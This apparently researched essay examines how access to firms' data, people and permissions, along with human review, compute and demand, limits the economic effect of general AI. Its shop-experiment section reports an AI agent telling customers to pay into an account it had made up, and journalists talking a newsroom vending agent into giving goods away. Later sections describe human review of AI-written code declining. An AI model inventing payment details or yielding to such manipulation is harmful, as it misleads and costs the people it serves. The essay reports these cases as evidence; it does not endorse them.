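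The court limited its decision to the facts before it and set no general rule about agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. The case went back to the lower court. Amazon told Engadget that it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps (*Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). The ruling does not require Amazon to help agents. Unless another law requires an owner to open its systems, the owner can still try to detect and block agents or close the accounts of customers who use them. The owner may also have a claim for breach of its terms of service, which the two computer-access laws don't settle.

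If other courts adopt this reasoning, users' consent will often be enough to keep an agent from breaking computer-access law, which would weaken one of the main ways owners can block agents. But the reasoning relies partly on how closely the assistant depends on its user. An agent that chose purchases for a month without instructions would look less like a tool, and a court might decide that its maker was the one accessing the store. A more capable agent could then have less permission than a simpler one.

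## Could a general AI obtain the access it lacks?

A general AI might get access the way new employees do, if a firm lets it in and answers its questions. It also has options that a new employee lacks. Its developer can buy records, it can direct experiments, and somebody can build a new company around it. The people who have written most about this agree that these routes exist but disagree about how long they take and what slows them down.

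### Four forecasts

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the most optimistic forecast. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or talked to the team. He called this the "onboarding problem" and thought a model might solve it by reading the company's documents and messages in a very long prompt. Longer reasoning and the ability to use a computer would then turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker". Firms would have to change their workflows to use earlier models, but he thought a remote worker would be so easy to add that the economic gains might come in a jump. He expected such systems by 2027, though with a lot of uncertainty, and acknowledged that regulation could slow their spread in medicine and law.

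Part of this has come true, since models can now use computers. But OpenAI still sends engineers to help customers of its Frontier platform, so at least some of those customers need more than a drop-in AI worker.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of some complex systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better. He expects these limits to slow AI at first, but thinks it will get around most of them over time, perhaps by designing a bigger accelerator or a cell test that replaces an animal test.

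Amodei assumes some access from the start. His definition of powerful AI, which he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, includes every interface that a person working online has. That covers the technical means to act, but not the owner's consent. He said more about consent in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026, where he described one fast curve for what models can do and another, behind it, for how quickly firms adopt them. His hunch was that AI of this kind would arrive in one to three years, and he was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive within ten. Trillions of dollars in revenue might then take another year or two, or conceivably five.

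Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, has doubts that come from using AI in his podcast business. Patel (2025) had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at such tasks. The models improved when he corrected them during a session but lost what they had learned when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

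Patel owned the files, knew what he wanted and could grant any permission, so lack of access can't explain why he still hired people. His case is good evidence that a model can have access and still fail because it doesn't retain feedback. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, replied that some fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that developers just hadn't made fine-tuning easy to use. He also thought other weaknesses hold models back more in most useful work.

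Patel has since changed his view only a little. In December 2025 he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. By early 2026 he rated the models at perhaps 7 out of 10 for choosing clips, but he still couldn't train them as he would an employee. He also told Amodei that people use slow adoption as an excuse for weak models. He argued that firms hire people all the time despite the trouble, and that they would find equally capable models easier to take on because an AI could read a firm's entire message history in minutes.

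This is a strong argument against blaming every disappointing result on a lack of access. It is weaker where mistakes are expensive, because managers, insurers and courts have long experience with employees' mistakes but very little with those of AI agents.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to determine how quickly AI takes effect. *AI as Normal Technology* separates new methods, the products built on them, early adoption, and the later adaptation of people and organisations. The two expect the full effects to take decades. A better model mainly speeds up the early stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they therefore say that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood their view.

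In July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, stood by the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Aschenbrenner expects this kind of self-improvement, so much of their disagreement is about whether AI will automate AI research. Even if it does, self-improvement would make the model more capable but would not give it access to any company's files.

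### Letting an agent in and answering its questions

The simplest route is for a company to connect an agent to its systems. Amodei says that before a large firm can use Claude Code, lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and somebody has to set up an account for each user. Executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Individual developers and start-ups adopt the same product many months earlier.

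Amodei also says that many large firms now take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because they find the product so useful. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's sales support his claim. By his account, revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Customers spending that much are almost certainly giving the models real work, although revenue doesn't show how sensitive the material they share is.

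Connecting an agent to a firm's systems gives it only what the firm has recorded. It can interview people to learn the rest. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2026) points out that a model may have to talk to people to get the context for a project, and that a prompt written for one project would be little use for the next. Amodei expects a future AI video editor to study Patel's past edits, then question him and his staff.

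Models can already conduct large numbers of interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. This shows that people will talk to an AI about their work, but they may not tell it everything a colleague would need to know.

The cost of interviewing employees is mostly staff time. If 200 employees each spend an hour answering an AI's questions and their time costs $60 an hour, the firm pays $12,000. The AI could also compare all 200 accounts and notice, for example, that a clerk's story about a refund fits the sales director's story about faulty pumps.

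Capability helps here, because a good interviewer knows what firms usually fail to write down. An agent renewing the hospital group's contract could ask the sales director whether she had promised the customer anything that isn't in the contract. It doesn't need to suspect a price freeze to ask that. But an interview can't recover what a former employee remembers, or a skill that its owner can't describe. The sales director could also refuse to answer, or misremember when the freeze ends.

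### Buying other people's records

A developer can pay for records of how people do a job, but an AI can learn general patterns from them much better than particular facts. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real documents from past and current jobs, which it would use to compare AI agents with human professionals. The contractors had to remove confidential and personal information first. A contract without names, prices and customer details is still a good example of how to write one, but it lacks most of what an agent would need to renew it.

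The contractors also had to decide for themselves what was confidential. An employer might disagree, and a developer that receives thousands of such files could end up holding another company's trade secrets.

Companies that have shut down are another source. Forbes reported in 2026 that some failed start-ups had sold their internal messages and e-mails to AI developers. These archives can show months of real decisions and arguments, including mistakes that a working firm would hide. But the companies all failed, most were small and young, and nobody is left to explain an ambiguous message. The employees probably never expected an outsider to read their messages.

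The bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, shows how sensitive such sales can be. In 2025, a non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business, including its customers' genetic data, for $305 million. More than two dozen US states had argued in court that the company needed each customer's consent to sell the data. The buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data.

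### Data that governments can open

Governments hold a lot of data and can require companies to share theirs. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to bring federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI together on one platform. The order gave the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. It kept existing rules on classified information, privacy and intellectual property.

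In December the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Such memorandums don't normally oblige anybody to hand over data. The order makes federal records easier for approved researchers to use, but it doesn't release them to everyone or open companies' private files.

The European Union's Data Act gives access to more of the data that private companies hold. Since September 2025, it has given people and firms that use connected products a right to the data their use generates. A hospital with a connected pump can ask the maker for the pump's operating data, or tell the maker to send it to another company. Products that go on sale from 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access to the data where that is relevant and technically feasible.

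So far the Act has given users a legal right that each must exercise individually, but it hasn't created a collection of data that a developer can download. A maker can refuse a request in exceptional cases if revealing a trade secret would very probably cause it serious economic damage. The recipient may not use the data to develop a competing product, and the biggest digital platforms, including Google and Microsoft, can't receive data from makers under this right. The hospital could use the Act to learn how often its pumps failed, but not what the sales director promised, because that promise isn't data from a pump.

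### Making new data

If nobody has the necessary facts, an AI may be able to discover them by experiment. Amodei expects AI to work as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and directs robots or people to carry them out, rather than only analysing data that biologists give it. The economist Tyler Cowen expects running experiments and gathering data for AI to become two big new kinds of job, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

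In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, reported a small example of an AI obtaining new data through experiments. GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, they had cut the cost of producing the protein by 40 per cent. The experiment covered only one standard protein, and people still prepared materials and supervised the equipment.

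More equipment allows more tests in each round, but each round still takes as long as its slowest reaction. If a project needs six rounds of a week each, ten times as many robots won't finish it sooner unless the extra results reduce the number of rounds. A better model can reduce that number by choosing better tests. Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments must wait for the results of others.

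Businesses can experiment too. A new supplier could offer different terms to 500 clinics and learn in a few months what established suppliers know about prices. It couldn't do this with the hospital group, which is a single customer and would remember the earlier offers.

### Companies with no past to learn

A new company has no old promises for an agent to overlook, and its founders can write down every decision from the start in a form that agents can search. It still has to earn customers' trust, get licences and rent premises, and some hospitals will buy only from suppliers with a long record.

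In a very small trial in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves. The business began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

The model had the access it needed for most of its decisions, but its judgement was poor. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the model only noted the request for later. It sold metal cubes at a loss and told some customers to pay into an account it had made up. It gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discounts, then brought them back within days. This supports Patel's complaint that models don't retain what they learn on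 the job.

Results improved in a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025. With newer models and better tools, the shop had far fewer loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic found that fixed procedures helped, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and compared them to institutional memory. The shop had started with no such memory and needed to build some within its first year. It still needed people to spot legal problems, since the agents nearly agreed to an onion futures contract, which US law has banned since 1958. A similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom ended more than $1,000 in the red after journalists persuaded it to give goods away.

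In 2026 Andon Labs moved to public premises, with a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Their AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. The Associated Press reported that the café sold a little over $5,700 of food and drink in its first weeks. Less than $5,000 of its budget of more than $21,000 remained, though much had gone on one-off set-up costs. These accounts cover too short a period to show whether the café can make a profit. 80,000 Hours, which discussed the experiments in August, lists AI's struggle to run a business among the year's main evidence about AGI.

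### Why a better model can make data more expensive

If companies built around AI start winning customers, established firms will have a strong reason to open their records to it. A rival's visible success also makes it easier for a manager to justify the risk of doing so. But a firm that shares a trade secret carelessly can lose legal protection for it, and privacy law may forbid a new use of customers' data even when the firm is willing.

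A more capable model often increases what a holder can gain by sharing, and for the same reason it increases what the holder can charge. Suppose a developer wants a hospital network's treatment records, and sharing them would cost the network $1.5 million in legal work, preparation and risk. They will agree only if the records add more than that to what the developer earns. If they do, suppose the two sides split the remaining gain equally:

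| Model | Earnings without the records | Earnings with them | What the records add | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $1m | $2m | $1m | No deal |
| Strong | $3m | $9m | $6m | $3.75m |
| Strong, and able to infer most of what the records show | $8m | $9m | $1m | No deal |

The weak model can't use the records well enough to justify sharing them, but the strong model can, so both sides gain $2.25 million. In the last row, there is no price because the model has found a substitute. Greater capability therefore raises the price only while it increases the value the records add.

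Higher value can also prevent a deal. If the developer needs the records of all five networks and each demands 30 per cent of the $6 million, their demands total $9 million. A buyer also can't easily judge private records without seeing them, and once it has seen them it may no longer need to pay. Joint training like the drug companies' avoids part of this problem because nobody has to hand over the raw data.

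A firm that uses an AI on its own records is in a better position than one that sells its data, because it is choosing a supplier, and competition among suppliers helps it keep most of the gain. Business customers tend to use several AI providers at once, according to *Contested Ground* (2025), probably because they are wary of depending on one. BCG's *How CEOs avoid AI vendor lock in risk* reports that some chief executives still worry about committing too much, too soon to a single platform.

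Narayanan and Kapur (2026) argue in *Up the Stack* that AI companies are moving from selling models to selling business products. They are reasonably concerned that this could make it harder for customers to switch suppliers. If an agent keeps five years of notes about a firm in its supplier's software, the supplier may control part of the firm's institutional memory. The right to export those notes in a usable form could then be worth more to the firm than a low starting price.

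### Results that take ten years

An AI can't buy a record of something that hasn't happened yet. A patient who starts a new drug in 2026 can't have a ten-year result before 2036. Following 10,000 patients for one year produces as many patient-years as following 1,000 for ten, but it can't reveal a harm that first appears in year eight. The same limit applies to data on how a new material ages.

Researchers can sometimes use an early sign instead, such as a blood test that predicts later disease. Amodei thinks reliable biological markers of ageing may be what longevity research needs most, because they would allow much faster trials. But researchers would have to check a marker against ten-year outcomes, at least for similar treatments, to know whether it predicts them. Large effects also take less time to detect than small ones. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved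 in nine months, though that approval didn't require ten-year results.

Hospitals that kept good records of patients they treated in 2016 already have ten-year results for older treatments. A competitor that started collecting data today could not have ten-year results until 2036, however capable its AI. Those hospitals can ask a high price for access, and patients who agreed only to treatment may object to the sale of their records.

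## How much would limited access hold back the economic effect of general AI?

Even if most firms gave a general AI access, some of their work would still have to wait for people to answer the AI's questions, check its results and sign off on them. A small amount of such work can hold back a very fast system, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows by how much.

### Amdahl's law

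In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share between them. The same reasoning applies to any job that AI shortens only in part:

speed-up = 1/(s + (1−s)/k)

Here s is the share of the original time that AI does not shorten, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes.

Suppose the medical-equipment firm's staff spend ten hours renewing the hospital group's contract. They spend eight hours reading, calculating and drafting, and two asking the sales director what she has promised, having her check the letter and getting it signed. An AI that works 100 times faster does the eight hours' work in about five minutes, so the whole job takes about two hours and five minutes and is done 4.8 times as fast as before.

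| Share of time AI does not shorten | Speed-up if AI does the rest 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |

Lack of access accounts for only part of s. Somebody may also have to visit the hospital, and a lorry has to deliver the pumps. If s is 20 per cent and access accounts for 15 of those 20 points, giving the AI full access would raise the speed-up from 4.8 to 16.8. If access accounts for only 5 points, the speed-up would rise to 6.3. Access will therefore be the main limit on AI only if s is large and lack of access accounts for most of it.

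The effect also depends on whether s measures staff time or waiting time. If the signature takes three weeks to arrive, a faster AI barely speeds up the contract. But a firm with a thousand contracts can wait for all the signatures at once, so the number it completes each month depends mainly on the staff time each one takes. Slow permission limits output more when each step needs the result of the previous one, as in a series of experiments.

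The share s will probably fall, because AI makes reducing it much more worthwhile. In the contract example, a model that worked 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would raise the speed-up only from 4.8 to 5. Cutting the two hours of questions and approvals to one would raise it from 4.8 to 9.3. A firm could cut that time by writing down what it has promised its customers, or by letting the AI renew small contracts without a signature.

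### How far more AI can make up for less access

Amdahl's law assumes that no amount of AI work can replace the two hours with the sales director. Sometimes it can replace part of them, for example if a model can work out from three years of invoices that the price has been frozen. Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for output from two equally weighted inputs, AI work A and access C, is:

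Y = (½A^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The table starts with one unit each of AI work and access, then raises AI work 100-fold and leaves access unchanged. The last column shows the share of income that goes to whoever provides the access, if each input earns what an extra unit of it would add to output.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the AI work | Output with unlimited AI work | Share of income going to access |
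|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | no limit | 9% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with s at 50 per cent, so both tables contain 1.98. At an elasticity of 2, the same improvement in AI multiplies output by 30. Much of the dispute about AI's economic effect is over the values of s and σ, which people can disagree about even when they agree on how capable AI will be.

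*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that economists who model growth from AI usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. In the equal-weights example, that would cap the gain from unlimited AI at between two and four times. But these values are based on how well machines have replaced labour across whole economies, so they may not apply to access. The elasticity probably varies a lot with the kind of access. It may be high for private data used to learn a general pattern, and it is close to zero for a legally required signature. It should also rise over time, because a firm that can't avoid an approval this month can change its rules by next year.

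### Models of slow growth and explosive growth

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to the whole economy. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI that replaced people in research could in principle make growth explode, but that the sectors that are hard to improve keep it bounded. As AI makes some things almost free, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever is still scarce, so further progress in the cheap things adds little to total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) reached a similar result for an economy in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. They found that human tasks that improve slowly hold growth back if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one.

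The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect. He calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. His method multiplies the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate by the average saving on each. For example, if AI cut costs by 15 per cent on 5 per cent of all work, the economy would save 0.75 per cent. Acemoglu then lowered his estimate because the evidence on savings came mostly from tasks that are easy for AI. He expected smaller savings on complicated tasks that depend on context, which include much of the work that needs institutional memory.

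Anthropic's estimate is roughly ten times higher. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company first calculated that widespread use of AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. It cut this to 1.0–1.2 points after allowing for tasks Claude fails at, and to 0.6–0.8 points after also allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up. The lowest range amounts to 6 to 8 per cent over ten years. The two estimates measure slightly different things, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

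Both estimates describe particular generations of AI. Anthropic used conversations from November 2025, and Acemoglu relied on still earlier studies. A general AI would raise both the share of tasks that firms can automate and the saving on each, so neither figure is a good guide to its eventual effect. Anthropic's adjustments to its estimate are more informative. Allowing for failed tasks lowered it more than allowing for bottlenecks did, so on these figures the models' own limits mattered more than bottlenecks at the time.

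Missing feedback may explain part of that failure. When software sent tasks straight to Claude, the success rate fell to 50 per cent for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimated that in ordinary chats it would fall to 50 per cent at about 19 hours. Its researchers think this is because people in a chat can correct Claude as it works. But people may also bring different tasks to a chat, so the gap doesn't measure how much their corrections help.

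*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposing case. In its model, research in one sector speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. If these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, growth accelerates without limit. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of work in other sectors was enough to produce a singularity within six years, meaning that the model's output became infinite.

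Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The two-input formula shows why. At an elasticity of 0.5, the highest possible output is 1 divided by the weight of the work left to people. If that weight is a half, unlimited AI can only double output. If it falls to a tenth, output can rise at most tenfold, and at a hundredth, a hundredfold. The slow-growth and fast-growth models are therefore compatible, but differ in whether the work left to people keeps shrinking.

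Lack of access is a weak objection to the first part of this scenario, because an AI company that automates its own software research already owns the code and experimental records, employs the experts and can grant every permission. It is a stronger objection to the second part, where AI has to start doing the work of hospitals and banks, although 5 per cent is a low requirement.

Trammell and Korinek reach a somewhat different conclusion in a review of such models. They find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, and that automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone. On this view, AI needs access to work across the rest of the economy before growth can change very much.

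*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a growth model in which AI takes over a task as data about it accumulates, and investing in a task produces more data. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, those with little data hold back the rest, so investment flows to them until their data catches up, and AI eventually automates everything. When tasks substitute easily, investors may keep funding those that already have plenty of data, and automation could stay confined to them. Poor substitutability therefore makes missing data a greater constraint at first, but also makes the data more worthwhile to collect. The argument works best for data that comes from doing the work, and less well for unrecorded promises or legal authority.

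### Human teams and copies of one model

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), who all work at Google DeepMind, give a different explanation for why AI has changed the economy so little so far. They argue that current models are increasingly competent, meaning skilled at particular tasks, but still bad at coordination, the ability to work well with others.

In the paper's main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores at each skill, which penalises a weak skill heavily. Either person alone has a competence of 1.8, but together they average 5 at each skill and have a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would beat either of them alone but lose to the pair, which a test comparing it with one person at a time would not show.

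Coordination, y, determines how large a firm can usefully grow. In the example, the best number of workers is 1.75/(1−y) − 1. A typical human score of 0.75 gives a firm of six workers, 0.9 gives about 16, and 0.99 gives 174. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and a single giant firm run by AI could take over a large market. Imas and colleagues think AI might eventually score above 1, because copies of a model can pass each other everything they are working on, while people share summaries that lose much of what they know. But in studies they cite of current AI agents, groups failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 per cent worse.

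This theory overlaps with the argument about access, since much of what people lose when they hand over work is institutional memory. But an AI copy can pass on only what somebody has given it. The model leaves out this limit by assuming that a firm renting a copy gets its full skill at once, with no files to connect and nothing for the copy to learn about the firm. Imas and colleagues stress that their results are scenarios based on their assumptions, not forecasts.

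The two explanations could be tested against each other. If coordination is the main problem, a single agent should already do well on small jobs in most firms, and the gains should fade as a firm adds more agents. If access is the main problem, the same agent should do much better in firms that have recorded their decisions and connected their systems.

### What companies say stops them

In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) report interviews with 16 people at 12 companies about how they use AI in software development. Seven companies used it only as an assistant to their programmers. Four let agents carry out limited tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one ran several agents together. Four of the 12 companies had tried more advanced uses than they were willing to put into regular work.

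The same four obstacles kept coming up:

- Information was scattered across many sources, and there was often too much for an agent to use at once.
- Models did badly with companies' private programming languages, tools and definitions.
- Agents' behaviour varied from one run to the next, and no automatic test could establish that their work did what people had intended.
- Confidentiality rules kept data on the company's premises, often forcing it to use smaller and weaker models.

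These correspond roughly to the four kinds of access. The last obstacle also shows that access and capability can work against each other, because a firm that protects its data by running a model on its own machines gets a less capable model. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information". The most advanced of the 12 companies kept its systems on one cloud platform and had little legacy software, which fits the access argument, although one company is weak evidence.

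Some of the obstacles aren't about access. A better model might behave more predictably, cope with more information and learn a private language from its manual. Some participants said it was faster to write code from scratch than to check an agent's on complicated or unusual tasks, which may simply mean the code was poor. The interviews can't measure how much effect each obstacle has. The researchers chose people who knew about AI, mostly at large companies, and a group of companies with an interest in the subject provided part of their funding. Participants may also have found it easier to blame their company's messy records than its reluctance to change.

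### A software company with few restrictions

If access were the main limit, a company that already gives AI wide access should see large gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test by studying one such company, a mid-sized software firm that paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (approved sets of changes to a program).

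The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other statistical methods gave smaller increases that could be due to chance, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

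The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

If AI did its part instantly, Amdahl's law implies that a 1.46-fold increase left about 68 per cent of the work for people, and a 2.09-fold increase left about 48 per cent. If AI was slower, less of the work was left for people. Either way, unlimited access to tools produced far less than a tenfold gain.

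Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and kept growing for at least nine months. Developers may have learned what information to give the tools and which jobs to trust them with, which would be a slow form of onboarding. But the models also improved over those months, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's earlier suggestion that AI is limited by its lack of unwritten knowledge about a code base. However, the newer projects also used more modern technology, which models may have learned better from public code.

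Checking soon became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of developers reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also commented less often on what they did review, and the share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

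In effect, the company made s smaller by asking for less expert feedback. This has done no obvious harm so far, since developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of fixes. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and problems with either could take years to appear.

### From written code to software that people use

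A pull request is still not a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The figures below show developers' output, relative to having no AI, after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

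| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues argue that human effort limits the later stages, where people review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. In the two-input example, that elasticity would limit the gain from unlimited AI to 26 per cent.

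That estimate may be too pessimistic. To make the mathematics manageable, Demirer and colleagues assume that people put the same effort into each later stage as before, but a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing. The counts also measure different things. AI may write longer code for the same result, which would exaggerate the gain at the first stage. A developer who works faster may also add more to the same projects without starting new ones. If each release now contains more improvements, a 30 per cent increase in releases understates the increase in useful software.

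The low elasticity also applies only while people have to take part in the later stages. In the same model, AI output that needs no review removes the limit at the review stage. AI tools have already gone from completing a line of code to submitting a whole pull request, and Demirer and colleagues found bigger gains with each generation of tools.

Sales and downloads should show whether the extra software was worth having. On four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps from mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data would miss any gains from software that companies build for their own use.

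### AI companies' own research

AI companies are perhaps the best place to see the effect of AI without access problems, because their engineers know the models well and the companies own the files the models need. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges, yet in September 2026 it reported no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

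These two statements are consistent. Suppose Anthropic's researchers used to spend 40 per cent of their time writing code and AI now writes all of it instantly. By Amdahl's law, they would work 1.67 times as fast, a substantial gain but less than a doubling. They would spend their remaining time choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. Anthropic can give Claude nearly any permission it likes, so the shortfall is evidence that something other than access to private files limits AI research, perhaps the model's judgement, the time experts need to check its work, or computing power.

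Public code gives some idea of how much human checking AI developers still do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers, and found signs of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, much the same as in early 2024. Among the heaviest users of agents, the share reviewed by people fell below 30 per cent. Part of that gap predates such agents, since people reviewed only about half of the same group's work in early 2024. The companies may also check their private code more carefully than the code they publish.

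### Review, computing power and customers

If firms solve the problem of access, something else will limit them next. In software, that limit is often already human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds that in many organisations, AI has increased the number of pull requests faster than people can review them. Some companies have responded by ending human review. StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person must stay responsible for every change. How much review limits AI therefore depends partly on company policy, and a company that makes medical pumps will probably keep more human review than one that makes games.

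Computing power is a bigger concern in AI research, where researchers have to test ideas by training models. If extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips, a hundred times as many would get little more done. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well research labour can substitute for computing power, using records of four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. The result depends heavily on whether progress requires experiments on the scale of the largest models or can come from small ones. If it requires large experiments, computing power may remain the limit even after AI does all of the thinking. The data can't settle this because they cover only four firms, in years when people did nearly all the research.

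*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several other possible limits on AI research, including a shortage of good data and the need for human labour if agents can do only some of the work. It also notes an argument that data would not become the bottleneck, because most progress in algorithms lets models learn more from the same data.

Ordinary companies need computing power too, but it seems to be a smaller obstacle for them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer grew about twentyfold in nine months, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer grew about 1.7-fold. Even at $856 a month, the tool cost far less than a software engineer's salary. But if spending kept growing that much faster than output, the company would eventually have to ration the tool's use.

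Customer demand may be the main limit on growth for many firms. The medical-equipment firm could give an AI its files, what its sales director remembers and the authority to sign, and renew every contract in an afternoon. The hospitals would still need only enough pumps to treat their patients. The firm would save staff time and might win some customers with lower prices, but it would have to sell something new to grow much beyond that.
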